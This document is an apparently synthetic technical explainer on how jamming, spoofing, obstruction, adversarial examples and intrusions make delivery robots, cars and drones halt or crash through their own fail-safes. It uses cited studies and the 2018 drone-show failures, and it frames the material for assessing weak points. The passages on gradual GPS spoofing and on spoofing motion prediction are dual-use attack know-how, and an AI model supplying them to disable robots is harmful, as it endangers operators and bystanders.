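# Tampering with the sensors and decision-making of autonomous robots: how minor interference can disable operations

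## How an autonomous robot senses, decides and stops

An autonomous robot is a machine that carries out a physical task without a person steering it. Driverless cars, delivery robots, drones, legged robots and many factory arms are examples. Nearly all of them run the same loop many times a second. Sensors take measurements, software uses these to work out where the robot is and what is nearby, more software chooses the next movement, and motors carry it out.

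A robot with a sound frame, a charged battery and working motors will still fail at its job if this loop breaks. People can break it on purpose, sometimes with little effort. The result is often a forced stop, in which interference makes the robot halt or abandon its task while its hardware stays intact.

### One delivery, stage by stage

Serve Robotics, a US company that had more than 2,000 sidewalk delivery robots at the end of 2025, describes a robot's typical day in its annual report for that year. The robot leaves a depot in the morning. When an order comes in from a platform such as Uber Eats, the robot drives to the restaurant and waits outside for staff to load the food. It then drives to the customer, who meets it at the curb and unlocks the cargo bin with an app. Remote supervisors monitor the fleet over video and help when necessary, for instance at intersections.

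As the delivery robot approaches a road crossing, lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses), cameras and ultrasonic sensors measure its surroundings. Serve's robots carry all three, while Starship lists twelve cameras, radar and time-of-flight sensors. Other sensors track the robot's own position and movement. A receiver for satellite navigation (GNSS, of which GPS is the best-known system) gives its position, inertial sensors (gyroscopes and accelerometers) measure rotation and acceleration, and encoders count the turns of the wheels. Each second, a GNSS receiver typically reports one to ten positions, a spinning lidar completes ten or twenty sweeps, a camera takes about thirty pictures, and an inertial sensor delivers hundreds of readings.

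The sensors produce only numbers, which perception software turns into a description of nearby objects and free space. *How neural networks help delivery robots navigate* (Pärnamaa, 2018) gives an engineer's example from Starship: a sensor can detect something ten meters away, but it is difficult to make a safe driving decision until the software has also identified what kind of object it is. The robot's object detector is a neural network that takes in an image and returns a list of boxes, one around each object it finds.

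Alongside perception, the robot performs localization, which means estimating its own position and orientation. Ordinary GNSS can be several meters off, enough to confuse a sidewalk with a traffic lane, so robots rarely use it alone. Starship's robots combine it with computer vision, which the company says makes them precise "down to the inch". Combining data from several sensors into one estimate is called sensor fusion.

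The usual method of merging sensor readings weights each source by its expected reliability. Suppose the wheel encoders and inertial sensors estimate the robot's position with a typical error of *a* meters, and GNSS estimates it with a typical error of *b* meters. If the errors are independent, the best merged estimate gives the GNSS reading a weight of *a*² / (*a*² + *b*²). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, that weight is one tenth, so a GNSS reading that is wrong by ten meters shifts the estimate by only one meter. But wheel-based estimates get worse with distance, because small slips add up. Once *a* has grown to 3, the same false reading shifts the estimate by five meters. Fusion therefore limits the effect of a false reading only while the other sensors are accurate. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) include this in the model of how errors spread in *SoK*, their review of 121 papers on sensor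 attacks, where a false reading spreads further only if it dominates the merged result.

The planner is the software that decides what the robot does next, and it usually has two levels. *Towards Autonomous and Safe Last-mile Deliveries with AI-augmented Self-driving Delivery Robots* (2023) describes a delivery robot whose global planner follows a list of waypoints on a map of fixed obstacles that engineers made beforehand. A local planner builds a second map from live lidar readings and steers around anything that has appeared since the first map was made. The engineers set both planners conservatively to put safety first.

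Starship sets its robots to cross roads conservatively. They cross only at places the company has mapped in advance and only when the software rates the crossing as safe, and Starship's *Robots and road users* (2022) warns that they might wait a little longer to make sure. On the sidewalk, they slow down for an object beside them and stop completely for an object in front. Newer robots have fewer explicit rules that an engineer could read. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports that Serve has replaced its hand-coded navigation rules with a single learned model that uses lidar and camera data, and that the early rollout cut supervisor interventions by a third.

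The planner sends a short message containing a speed and a rate of turn, and a controller makes the wheels match it. *A Unified AI, Embedded, Simulation, and Mechanical Design Approach* (Gamar, Abduljalil and colleagues, 2025) describes a small delivery robot, built at Mansoura University in Egypt, whose main computer sends these messages by wire to a separate chip. The chip compares the commanded speed with the measured speed of the wheels and adjusts the motor power to close the gap. If no valid command arrives for 200 milliseconds, it sets the power to zero. The robot's top speed is 3 meters a second, so it travels at most 60 centimeters before the motors cut out. The main computer therefore has to deliver at least five valid commands a second, and the robot stops if they arrive too late, even when nothing else is wrong.

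A robot that cannot resolve a situation itself can ask a human operator for help. Pärnamaa gives the example of electric scooters appearing on sidewalks when the object detector has never learned about them. The detector's output disagrees with the other sensors, the robot requests help, and deliveries slow down. Such requests are now fairly rare. Lee (2026) reports in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that delivery robots in Seoul cover 99.2 percent of their distance without human intervention, which amounts to more than 7,000 kilometers a month. According to Rojas, one operator there can supervise more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start. That staffing works because robots normally need help one at a time. If twenty needed it in the same minute, most would have to stand and wait, and a robot that has lost its radio link cannot get remote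 help at all.

### What cars, drones and arms cannot do without

Driverless cars, ground robots and drones share this architecture, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but they depend on different parts of it. A driverless car has to know which lane it is in, so it matches its sensor readings against a detailed map and relies heavily on fusion. It must also constantly track other vehicles and predict where they will go, which a slow sidewalk robot can do more crudely. If something goes wrong, the car can simply brake and stay where it is.

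A drone cannot simply stop in flight, because it must keep producing the right thrust to stay in the air. It cannot do without its inertial sensors. Zhang and colleagues report that the stabilizing controller in PX4, a widely used drone autopilot, runs at 400 cycles a second, and that the layer above it, which keeps the drone on its path, runs at 100 to 250. A drone that loses GNSS can usually still hold itself level, though it may drift. A few tenths of a second of bad gyroscope data are much more serious. Legged robots are closer to drones than to cars in this respect, because they too need constant balance.

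A robot arm bolted to a factory floor uses encoders in its joints, rather than satellite navigation, to track the position of its hand. It often also has a camera to find the object and a force sensor to detect contact. When the power is off, brakes normally hold the arm in place, so the danger comes from its movement. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, links attacks on machines that handle objects near people to a risk of physical injury.

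### Ways to interfere

Jamming means overwhelming a sensor so that it returns no usable reading. Radio noise can jam a GNSS receiver, and strong light can blind a camera. The attacker does not have to touch the robot, but must be within radio range of the receiver or have a line of sight to the camera. Jamming is usually easy to notice because readings disappear or become obviously wrong.

Spoofing is feeding a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. It requires the same access as jamming but is harder, because the false signal has to be convincing. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a civilian drone that someone hijacked with false GPS signals. Jamming deprives the software of data, which gives it a reason to stop the robot, whereas a successfully spoofed robot may carry on in the wrong place. A clumsy spoof that conflicts with the other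 sensors can also make the robot stop.

Physical obstruction takes the least skill. A person at or near touching distance can cover a lens with a hand, a sticker or mud, or someone can simply stand in the robot's path. Protesters have immobilized robotaxis by placing a traffic cone on the hood.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by optimization so that a learned model gives a wrong output. For an image *x* with correct label *y* and a model *f*, the attacker looks for a small change *d*, within a size limit, that makes the error of *f*(*x* + *d*) measured against *y* as large as possible. The altered image may look unremarkable to a person. Outside the laboratory, the attacker has to place the change within the camera's sight, as a printed patch or a pattern on a sign, and it has to keep working as distance and light change. Tests also differ in how much access the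 attacker has to the model. In a white-box test, researchers assume the attacker knows the model's internals. In a black-box test, as Xing and colleagues define it, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the results. About two thirds of the adversarial attacks on machine vision that Li and colleagues tabulate are white-box. These white-box results show that a weakness exists, but they are weaker evidence of what a stranger on the street could do to a commercial robot whose software is secret.

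In a software intrusion, an attacker bypasses the sensors by breaking into the robot's computer, or the servers that manage the fleet, and changing commands or shutting programs down. Xing and colleagues name default passwords and unencrypted connections as common ways in. The attacker needs a network path, which can be used from another country, or sometimes access to a physical port. One break-in at the fleet's servers could also reach every robot at once, whereas a jammer affects only robots within its range.

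### Why the machine stops

Every robot of this kind has a fail-safe response, a programmed action it takes when its information fails the software's checks. A ground robot stops, while a drone may hover, land or return to where it took off. Serve's robots have a mechanical brake that engages automatically after a power, electronic or computer failure. Their emergency braking also overrides a remote supervisor who is about to steer them into something.

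Regulations require a driverless car that can no longer handle the driving to perform a "minimal risk maneuver", which normally ends in a standstill. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for such a maneuver, including heavy rain, fog, objects on the road, unreliable sensor information, an interrupted radio connection and cyberattacks on the traffic management system. A deliberate act can therefore lead to the same maneuver as bad weather.

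The reasoning behind it, as *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) explains, is that less motion means less risk of a crash. A crash is also much worse than a needless stop. If it were 10,000 times as bad, the robot should stop whenever the chance that driving on will end in a crash exceeds one in 10,000, even though almost every such stop will turn out to have been unnecessary. This is surely the right policy for a machine that shares a sidewalk with children.

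Stopping when in doubt makes sense if doubt arises by accident and not too often. But someone who can cause doubt at will can stop the robot at will without defeating the safety system, because the safety system itself triggers the stop. The stop can also outlast its cause. Under the EU rules that Kröger and Brettin quote, a fully automated vehicle may move again only after self-checks or an operator have confirmed that the reason for stopping is gone. An international standard, ISO 23793-1, always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes. A few seconds of interference could therefore stop a vehicle for as long as it takes a person to respond.

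A stopped robot is not always safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) distinguishes the minimal risk condition, the state in which the maneuver ends, from a safe state, because the remaining risk may still be unacceptably high. Tandon and colleagues describe a food delivery robot that blocked a fire truck in 2025 and about ten robotaxis that stopped together in the traffic lanes of a San Francisco neighborhood in 2023. Such blockages can happen without an attacker, and they look much the same from the outside whether the cause is tampering or an operator's error. When a cluster of delivery robots clogged a Chicago sidewalk in 2026, the operator, Coco, blamed a deployment error that had made several of them reroute at once, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

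Interference that gets past a robot's defenses can have three outcomes. The robot may stop, with its hardware intact and its task unfinished. It may do the wrong thing, such as driving down the wrong street or picking up the wrong object. Or it may be destroyed, usually by falling or hitting something. The same false GNSS signal could halt a delivery robot if the software detects a conflict with the wheel encoders, send it into the road if the software does not, and make a drone crash into a building. Stopping a robot may take only a signal bad enough to fail a check, whereas steering it to a particular place takes a false signal that is precise, sustained and strong enough to survive sensor fusion.

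## Tracing how a small sensor error stops the whole machine

To find out whether tampering will halt a robot, misdirect it or do nothing, an assessor has to trace the false or missing reading from the sensor to the motors. The first step is to list everything the robot needs to keep moving.

### Listing what the robot depends on

The list has one line for each channel, which is a separate source of information that the software uses. Each line records what the channel measures, which programs use it, whether another channel can replace it, and what the robot does when it is lost. For a delivery robot's GNSS receiver, the line might record that localization uses it, that the wheel encoders and cameras can replace it for a few minutes, and that the robot then stops. The radio link and the fail-safe software also belong on the list.

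In *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) compared commercial systems and academic designs and identified 12 functions that cars, drones and warehouse vehicles combine in different ways. Five take sensor data directly: object detection, localization, distance measurement, speech recognition, and segmentation, which marks out lanes and road surface. The other seven, which include object tracking, route planning and motor control, use only the output of earlier functions. The researchers traced every route from a sensor to the motors and found 44.

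Xu and colleagues then counted 103 kinds of spoofing that could send a false reading down these routes. Earlier researchers had carried out 26 of them, and nobody had considered the other 77. The team judged that 41 of the 77 needed only existing techniques, while 36 rested on untested assumptions. They tested two of these assumptions. Using recorded driving data, they made a detector misjudge the position of the car in front by adding an object near that car. In a simulation, they altered two places to look more alike, and a vehicle at an intersection then calculated that it was on a straight road it had passed earlier. Neither experiment involved a moving vehicle, so most of the 77 are possibilities for an assessor to check rather than known weaknesses.

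The map is useful mainly because errors in different sensors can cause the same failure. An indoor robot that finds its position with cameras has no GNSS receiver to spoof, but a false position would still mislead its planner. Xu and colleagues left jamming out of their study because they considered it crude and easy to detect, but jamming can make a robot halt even when the robot detects it. Every line of the list therefore needs two tests, one with a false reading and one with no reading.

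### Following an error link by link

A map of routes shows where an error could travel, but not whether it will get through. Zhang and colleagues' System Error Propagation Graph is a diagram of nodes joined by links, and each link has a condition that must hold before an error can pass. A node can be an attack (such as false laser pulses), an error inside the software (detecting a car that does not exist) or a physical result (hard braking). A link can start from several nodes at once. For example, if a car overlooks a pedestrian only when its camera and lidar both miss the person, the link to that error requires both failures.

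The nodes have attributes, which the researchers grade coarsely, usually as low, medium or high:

- Precision is how closely the attacker controls the error. Low precision means the reading is wrong, but not in a way the attacker chose.
- Continuity is how reliably the error lasts from one sensor reading, or frame, to the next. An attack that works in fewer than 90 percent of frames gets a medium grade at best.
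- Intensity is how far the error exceeds the faults that the sensor produces anyway.
- Distance is how far from the vehicle the false event appears to be. Only a close one calls for an immediate reaction.

Two further attributes record whether the vehicle is moving and whether the error changes over time.

An error normally keeps its grades as it passes from one program to the next, but some programs change them. For example, tracking software keeps a running record of each object, so an error can persist through frames where the attack failed. This can raise the error's continuity grade from medium to high.

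Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the method with an attacker who sends laser pulses into a car's lidar so that it registers a vehicle ahead that is not there. On the direct path, the detector reports the vehicle, the report remains after fusion with the camera data, and the planner brakes hard. But the planner brakes hard only for a close object, and close objects are the hardest to fake. A real car a few meters away returns a dense cloud of points, while the attacker can insert only a limited number within a narrow angle. Faking anything within five meters remains difficult against modern lidars and robust detectors, so the direct path usually fails at this step.

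Attacking through motion prediction avoids the problem because the attacker doesn't have to fake a close object. The false vehicle appears at medium range and moves. The tracker opens a record for it, and the prediction software extends its apparent motion over the next few seconds. If the false vehicle is 25 meters ahead and seems to be closing at 7 meters a second, a three-second forecast puts it 4 meters away, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted conflict. The attacker does have to keep the false vehicle moving plausibly over many frames. Zhang and colleagues think this is achievable with existing techniques, but they based that on earlier work and did not test it on a car.

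In each of three related experiments on recorded drives, a modest error grew as it moved downstream. Switching a nearby car's label between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second made the tracker discard the car's history, and the forecast of its motion disappeared. Delaying the lidar data by one second made a fusion-based detector miss a vehicle ten meters ahead. An error of less than a meter in the self-driving car's own position produced a forecast in which another vehicle accelerated toward it. Recorded data cannot show what the self-driving car would have done next, because nothing in a recording responds to the planner.

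The graphs depend on expert judgment. Two specialists drew each one separately and then settled their differences, and 15 security researchers checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90 percent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each point, but only 53 percent were satisfied with how they represented uncertainty. That complaint is fair, because a grade of "medium" is not a probability. A graph can rule out a path or suggest a test, but an operator cannot use it to predict how often an attack will work.

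### Why many laboratory attacks never reach the wheels

In most published attacks, the sensor error stops before it affects the whole machine, or nobody has checked how far it spreads. In *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that 74.6 percent of the studies they surveyed had tested only the attacked component, not the vehicle. They also cite a case in which fooling a camera's object detector up to 98 percent of the time could still fail to affect object tracking.

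An attack's success rate per frame is a poor guide to its success over a whole drive. Suppose a tracker forgets a car only after the detector has missed it in 60 frames in a row, or two seconds of video. If the detector has a 98 percent chance of missing the car in each frame, independent of the other frames, the chance of 60 misses in a row is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 percent. At 70 percent per frame, even ten misses in a row would happen less than 3 percent of the time. Real frames resemble their neighbors, so misses cluster and the attacker's true odds are better than these figures.

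*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested whether attacks that hide objects from a detector also disrupt driving. It ran representative attacks in a closed loop, where the software's decisions change what its sensors register next. None of the earlier attacks caused a collision or a traffic violation. Attacks that the researchers redesigned around the whole driving system were considerably more effective, so the original failures came partly from poor design and do not prove that the vehicles were robust. In the same work, misdetection rates above 70 percent could leave the driving unchanged, and *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites this finding to argue for closed-loop tests on real hardware.

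Attack studies have mostly avoided one obstacle, sensor fusion. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization that Zhang and colleagues tabulate, researchers had evaluated only four against a system that uses it. Outdoors, weather, lighting and ignorance of the target's software make attacks less precise. Errors are also hard to sustain. In one study, keeping a prediction error going for six frames was much harder than causing it once. Other errors matter only in certain scenes, such as misreading a traffic sign at a junction where the map lacks the correct information.

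The test systems are also often too simple. Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, chooses between several prediction methods. Researchers have fooled one of these, a neural network, but Apollo uses it only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings. Apollo may make no forecast for an object that is barely moving. One published attack relies on a false forecast for a parked car, but Apollo would never have produced that forecast.

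The evidence that laboratory attacks fall short is strong for collisions but probably much weaker for forced stops. Nearly all of this research tried to make a vehicle do something specific and dangerous, such as hit a car it had failed to detect, which takes a convincing error that lasts. A false obstacle must also persist for several frames before a planner brakes for it, but a stop that begins with missing or contradictory data needs almost no precision.

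### What must be true of the robot before an attack works

A propagation graph describes a type of robot, but an assessor has a particular one with its own sensors, software version and settings. Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2024) measured how much such details matter in *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness*. They studied six well-known kinds of interference with drones and similar vehicles, involving satellite signals, sound, magnetic fields, electromagnetic noise and projected images. They considered each kind at the strength earlier researchers had demonstrated on real hardware and in a worst case where the attacker overcomes every technical limit. At first, they could reproduce only six of the resulting 12 attacks.

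In one trial, false GPS signals did not change the drone's estimated position. Its receiver also used other satellite systems, and its inertial sensors contradicted the false motion. The attack worked only after the researchers swapped the receiver and changed how much weight the software gave each sensor.

They then built a tool to search for such prerequisites systematically. It flies the same simulated mission with and without interference, and counts an attack as successful only if the mission goes wrong with interference but not without it, because drones also drift and crash in gusts of wind. The tool varies seven things: the type of vehicle, its sensors, the control software, the software version, the flight mode, the settings and the surroundings. Attacks needed an average of 4.4 kinds of prerequisite, many of which the original papers had not mentioned. With the prerequisites met,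 11 of the 12 attacks worked. The results of 33 real-world trials agreed with the simulations.

Small differences often determined whether interference caused a crash. Sound that made a drone crash had no effect on a ground rover, which does not need to balance. When interference affected one or two of a drone's three gyroscopes, the drone wobbled briefly until the software switched to an unaffected one. Under magnetic interference, a recent version of the ArduPilot autopilot flew normally, an older one lost height, and the oldest of the three crashed. When Kim and colleagues reported the attacks to the developers of three autopilots, some replied that up-to-date hardware and well-tuned filters would counter them. This was largely true of magnetic interference but not of sound.

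To estimate how common the prerequisites are, the team examined 30,059 flight logs that users had posted online between 2016 and 2023. They concluded that, on average, 57.08 percent of actual users were vulnerable. The figure needs careful reading:

- It includes the worst-case attacks, several of which nobody has shown to work on hardware. For crashing a drone that runs ArduPilot, five of the six demonstrated attacks scored zero.
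- All but 101 of the logs came from a single autopilot, PX4, and from people who chose to upload them. A commercial delivery fleet may look quite different.
- Many of the individual results sit close to 61 percent because, on PX4, most attacks work once the vehicle is of the right type and flying itself. The average therefore partly measures how many people were using autonomous flight.
- A log shows that an attack could work on that drone, but not that anyone nearby has the means to try it.

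Kim and colleagues also report lower success rates for attackers who know nothing about the target's setup. On PX4, such an attacker could crash the drone in 25.5 percent of cases and make its mission fail in 47.2 percent. On ArduPilot, the figures were 21 and 30.4 percent. Interrupting the mission was easier than causing a crash with both autopilots. Attackers who knew the setup and could choose the best method for it succeeded 2.9 times as often on average, and could make every mission fail on PX4. Keeping software versions and settings private therefore helps, but an operator should not rely on it, since anyone can buy the same model and study it.

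### When the fail-safe response causes the crash

Kim and colleagues traced four of the 12 attacks to design flaws in fail-safe logic, the software that is supposed to protect the drone. They found the flaws by switching off one protection after another.

When sound disturbed all the drone's inertial sensors, ArduPilot first treated the false readings as vibration in the frame. It switched to a simpler method of combining sensor data, which copes better with vibration but is less accurate, and the drone lost control and crashed. With that response disabled, the drone stayed stable for 50 seconds longer, until the software found a large disagreement between the corrupted inertial sensors and GNSS and stopped using GNSS. This usually makes sense, because buildings often distort satellite signals and inertial sensors seldom fail, but here the software rejected the working GNSS and kept relying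 on the corrupted sensors. When the researchers disabled this response too, the software rejected the compass in the same way, computed a wildly wrong heading, and turned the drone toward it so sharply that it crashed again.

ArduPilot can respond effectively by handing control to a human pilot, but the conditions for this are stricter than for its other responses, so it happened last or not at all. When the researchers changed the software so that the handover took effect, the drone stayed fairly steady under the same interference. In PX4, one of the protections waited until the drone had tilted by 60 degrees, which is too late to recover, and then only sent a warning or released a parachute if the drone had one. Handing over control earlier kept PX4 steady too.

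The repair creates a problem for anyone who runs robots without pilots, because it replaces a crash with an interruption that a person must handle. It works only if that person is watching and can take over within seconds. Each fail-safe response should therefore have its own line on the list of dependencies that notes which sensor the software will drop when two disagree. A test that disturbs one sensor and records only that sensor's output would have missed all three of ArduPilot's flaws.

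### The price of needing every channel

Suppose a robot halts whenever it loses any one of its required channels. If the losses are independent, the share of time in which the robot can work is the product of the channels' availabilities:

*A* = *A*₁ × *A*₂ × … × *A*ₙ

A robot that needs five independent channels, each working 99 percent of the time, can operate 95.1 percent of the time (0.99⁵). In a ten-hour day, one such channel would stop the robot for six minutes, and five would stop it for about 29. With ten channels, availability falls to 90.4 percent.

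The formula also shows why minor tampering can have a large effect. If someone reduces just one of the five channels to 80 percent, the robot's availability drops to 76.8 percent, even though the other four work as well as before. If one channel is lost completely, availability falls to zero. Adding sensors makes a robot harder to deceive, but if the software requires every one of them, it also adds more ways to stop the robot.

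Parts of a robot that seem independent can fail together in several ways. One cause can disable many sensors at once, as heavy rain does to cameras and lidar. In the drones that Kim and colleagues studied, electromagnetic interference could corrupt the wiring that carries data from all the sensors, but ArduPilot's fail-safe logic assumes that at least one type of sensor is still accurate. Errors also spread between programs. Zhang and colleagues point out that object detection, motion prediction and planning all use the vehicle's estimate of its own position, so a false position can impair all three even when their own sensors are working. Software can also make the use of one sensor depend on another, as when false inertial readings made ArduPilot discard GNSS data.

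If a robot needs every channel to work, overlapping outages slightly increase the share of time it can run, on average. With five channels that each work 99 percent of the time, the robot can run 95 percent of the time if the outages never coincide and 99 percent if they always do. But overlap makes backups less useful, because a spare sensor cannot help when it fails at the same time as the main one.

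Deliberate interference is a more basic problem for the calculation, because a figure of 99 percent describes accidental failures, whereas an attacker chooses when a channel fails. The product is still useful for comparing designs, but it does not predict how a robot will perform under attack.

The formula also leaves out the time a robot needs to restart. A channel that drops out for two seconds every five minutes is 99.3 percent available. If the robot needs another minute for restart checks after each dropout, it stands still for 62 of every 300 seconds and can work only 79 percent of the time. Most of the loss comes from the recovery procedure, which the operator can change.

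### Four measurements for every test

Tests of cameras, gyroscopes and planners use different units, so their results are hard to compare unless each test also records the same facts about the robot's task. Four such facts are enough for most purposes.

| Measurement | What to record |
|---|---|
| Smallest interference that stops the task | The weakest or briefest disturbance that makes the robot halt or abandon its task in at least half of repeated runs |
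| Time to stop | The time from the start of the interference until the robot halts or gives up |
| Time to recover | The time from the end of the interference until the robot is working on its task again |
| Whether a person must attend | Nobody, a remote operator, or somebody on site |

The smallest interference has a different unit for each channel, such as meters of position error, seconds without a camera image, or degrees per second of false rotation. The threshold of half the runs is a convention, and an operator with little tolerance for stops could choose one in ten. Each series also needs runs without interference, as in the simulations by Kim and colleagues, because robots also stop for other reasons. If a robot crashes or takes a wrong turn before it stops, the tester should record that separately from forced stops.

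A robot that stops soon after losing a sensor can lose less working time than one that keeps running for longer. Suppose one robot halts half a second after losing its lidar and resumes by itself three seconds after the signal returns. Another can run for five seconds without lidar, but once it stops, a worker has to come and restart it, which takes 20 minutes. Ten separate one-second losses would stop the first robot for 35 seconds in total and would not stop the second. A single six-second loss would stop the first for 8.5 seconds and the second for 20 minutes.

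## Testing position and motion sensing

On most outdoor robots, the GNSS receiver is the first channel to test because it relies on a very weak signal. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometers up, and their signal reaches the robot's antenna at about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter one kilometer away with a similar antenna could match the satellite's signal using one 400-millionth of the power. The receiver can detect such a faint signal only because each satellite repeats a code that the receiver already knows and searches for, and modest radio noise on the same frequency is enough to prevent detection.

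Civilian GPS signals can be spoofed because their codes are public. Bhatti and Humphreys note in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that these signals are unencrypted and their specifications are open to anyone, whereas military GPS codes are unpredictable by design.

A jammed receiver reports no position, while a spoofed one keeps reporting a false position that looks normal. A second receiver is a good backup if the first one breaks, but it helps little against jamming or spoofing because the same signals reach both antennas.

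GNSS also supplies the exact time, and machines can depend on it without anyone having documented this. Trucks in the European Union carry tachographs, which record drivers' working hours. According to gov.pl's *When GPS lies* (2026), an article on a Polish government website, disrupted satellite time has stopped trucks with working engines in northern Poland. If a robot uses satellite time to align its sensor readings, the list of dependencies should include it separately.

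### How long a robot can bridge a gap

When GNSS drops out, the robot can estimate its movement from its inertial sensors. The accelerometer's readings give speed when added up over time, and speed added up over time gives distance. Any constant error is therefore added up twice. An acceleration error *a* that lasts for *t* seconds produces a position error of

*e* = ½ *a* *t*²

A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, puts the position estimate off by half a meter after 10 seconds, 18 meters after 60 seconds and 450 meters after five minutes. A tilt error of only 0.06 degrees is enough to cause this, because the software then counts a small part of gravity as forward acceleration. Gyroscope errors are worse because they make the tilt error grow. A gyroscope with a constant error of 0.01 degrees per second puts the position off by about 62 meters after a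 minute, even if the accelerometer is perfect.

An assessor can rearrange the formula to find how long a robot has before its error reaches a limit: *t* = √(2*e*/*a*). A sidewalk robot that must know its position to within half a meter has 10 seconds, while a drone over open fields that can tolerate an error of 20 meters has 63 seconds. An accelerometer with a quarter of the error only doubles the time.

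Ground robots usually last much longer than this, because they can count wheel turns. If wheel slip causes an error of 1 percent of the distance traveled, a robot moving at 1.5 meters a second is off by only 90 centimeters after a minute. A robot that can match its camera or lidar readings to a map may not drift at all. A drone over water has neither wheels nor landmarks, so its limit is close to what the formula gives.

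Bridging can also hide the loss of GPS from the operator. In 1995 the cable to the GPS antenna of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The GPS unit switched to estimating position from compass and speed readings, and the crew did not notice. Bhatti and Humphreys recount that the ship was 31 kilometers off its track by the time it ran aground near Nantucket. A test of bridging should therefore record both how far the robot drifts and whether it reports the loss to its operator.

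### Two drone shows that failed in 2018

On October 27, 2018, 100 drones took off over Victoria Harbour in Hong Kong to mark the tenth anniversary of the city's Wine and Dine Festival. They were supposed to form the number 10 and a birthday cake, as they had on the two previous evenings. Soon after the start, 46 of them left formation and came down in the water. The damage was at least HK$1 million (US$127,500), according to the South China Morning Post's *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming*. Unmanned Airspace mentions no reports of injuries. The organizers canceled that evening's second show and Sunday's show.

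The cause remains in dispute. Anthony Lau, executive director of the Hong Kong Tourism Board, which organized the festival, said the police had ruled out hacking and concluded that someone had jammed the GPS signal. In the South China Morning Post's *Drone display at Hong Kong Wine & Dine Festival cancelled*, the security researcher Anthony Lai asked why a deliberate jammer would have affected only some of the drones, and suggested that the drones might have interfered with one another. Rex Ngan, founder of a Hong Kong association of professional drone operators, thought someone had probably pointed a device at the drones from the shore, but he also told a radio program that mobile phone networks could be the cause. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Dozens of Drones Crash after GPS Jammed Causing HK$1M in Damages* reports that SkyMagic, the company that flew the drones, confirmed the incident but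 declined to give details during the investigation.

Lai's question does not rule out a jammer, because the strength of an interfering signal varies with distance and direction, and drones at the edge of its range may keep a usable position while their neighbors lose it. A loss of GNSS is the best-supported explanation, but the evidence that someone caused it on purpose is weaker. The South China Morning Post editorial *Lessons to be learned from Hong Kong drones fiasco* said that jamming was the most likely cause and that the police might never find the culprit.

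There are also two accounts of how the drones came down. Lau said they had technology to guide them back to their take-off point, but the interfering signals were so strong that many "just dropped from the air". Ngan said they landed on the water when they detected a signal interruption. Ngan's account fits better with how drones work, because losing GNSS does not stop the motors or gyroscopes, and a drone without a position can normally still descend under control. It also explains why the return function did not help, since a drone cannot fly back to a point without a position fix. However, Ngan was an outside expert who did not help run the show.

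If Ngan is right, the interference damaged none of the 46 drones, and they came down in the sea because their fail-safe response was to land on the spot. That response is sensible over an empty field, but whoever chose it had evidently not considered what it would do over a harbor.

A larger show had failed six months earlier in the Chinese city of Xi'an. On April 29, 2018, the company EHang set a world record there by flying 1,374 drones at once. When it repeated the show for a paying audience on May 1, part of the formation drifted apart and some drones fell. *Drones drop from sky during performance* (Cheng and Huo, 2018) reports that EHang first blamed the many electronic devices in the crowd. According to Gong's *Why Ehang's record-breaking 1,374-drone show became a disaster?*, the company spoke of "targeted jamming" days later, after examining data from 496 affected drones. A translated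 Chinese news report in the RNT Foundation's *China Drone Show Spoiled by GPS/GNSS Jamming* (2018) adds that the communication and flight systems had worked normally, but the drones' position and height data were abnormal.

EHang had an obvious interest in blaming an outside cause, and it never identified a source of interference. An engineer at a state aerospace company told Cheng and Huo that either strong radio transmissions or faults in the code could explain the failure. Possible interference affected 36 percent of the drones in Xi'an and 46 percent in Hong Kong, enough to spoil both shows. According to Gong, a drone that loses GPS usually holds its height, drifts with the wind, and then gradually descends and lands. The main difference between the shows was that the Xi'an drones flew over a city, where such a descent endangers people below, and the Hong Kong drones flew over a harbor,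 where it destroys the drone.

Natural disturbances can also disrupt satellite positioning. In 2024 Hong Kong called off drone shows on September 30 and October 1 because disturbances in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere, had spoiled satellite reception. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ10*, a written reply to a legislator, explains that the operators had rehearsed on the day of each show and that nobody can predict such disturbances precisely. For government shows, officials generally monitor radio frequencies at the site, and operators have to assess the stability of satellite signals in advance. These checks cannot stop interference that begins in mid-flight, but an operator who finds poor reception before take-off can cancel the show without putting the drones at risk.

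### Steering a drone and a yacht with false signals

In 2012 and 2013, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated spoofing in two trials. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the first, which took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was an unmodified ten-pound drone of a kind that police forces used. It hovered at about 60 feet, and the transmitter stood on a hill 620 meters away.

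The counterfeit signals at first matched the real ones, so the drone's receiver switched to them without any visible jump. The researchers then slowly shifted the reported position away from the hover point. The autopilot flew the drone in the opposite direction to correct an error that did not exist. A safety pilot stood by to take over.

The drone's software took height from an altimeter and ignored the GPS figure, but it still used vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height. The researchers used this dependency to force the drone sharply downward in the last three runs. A list of dependencies that recorded only the altimeter as the source of height would have missed the weakness.

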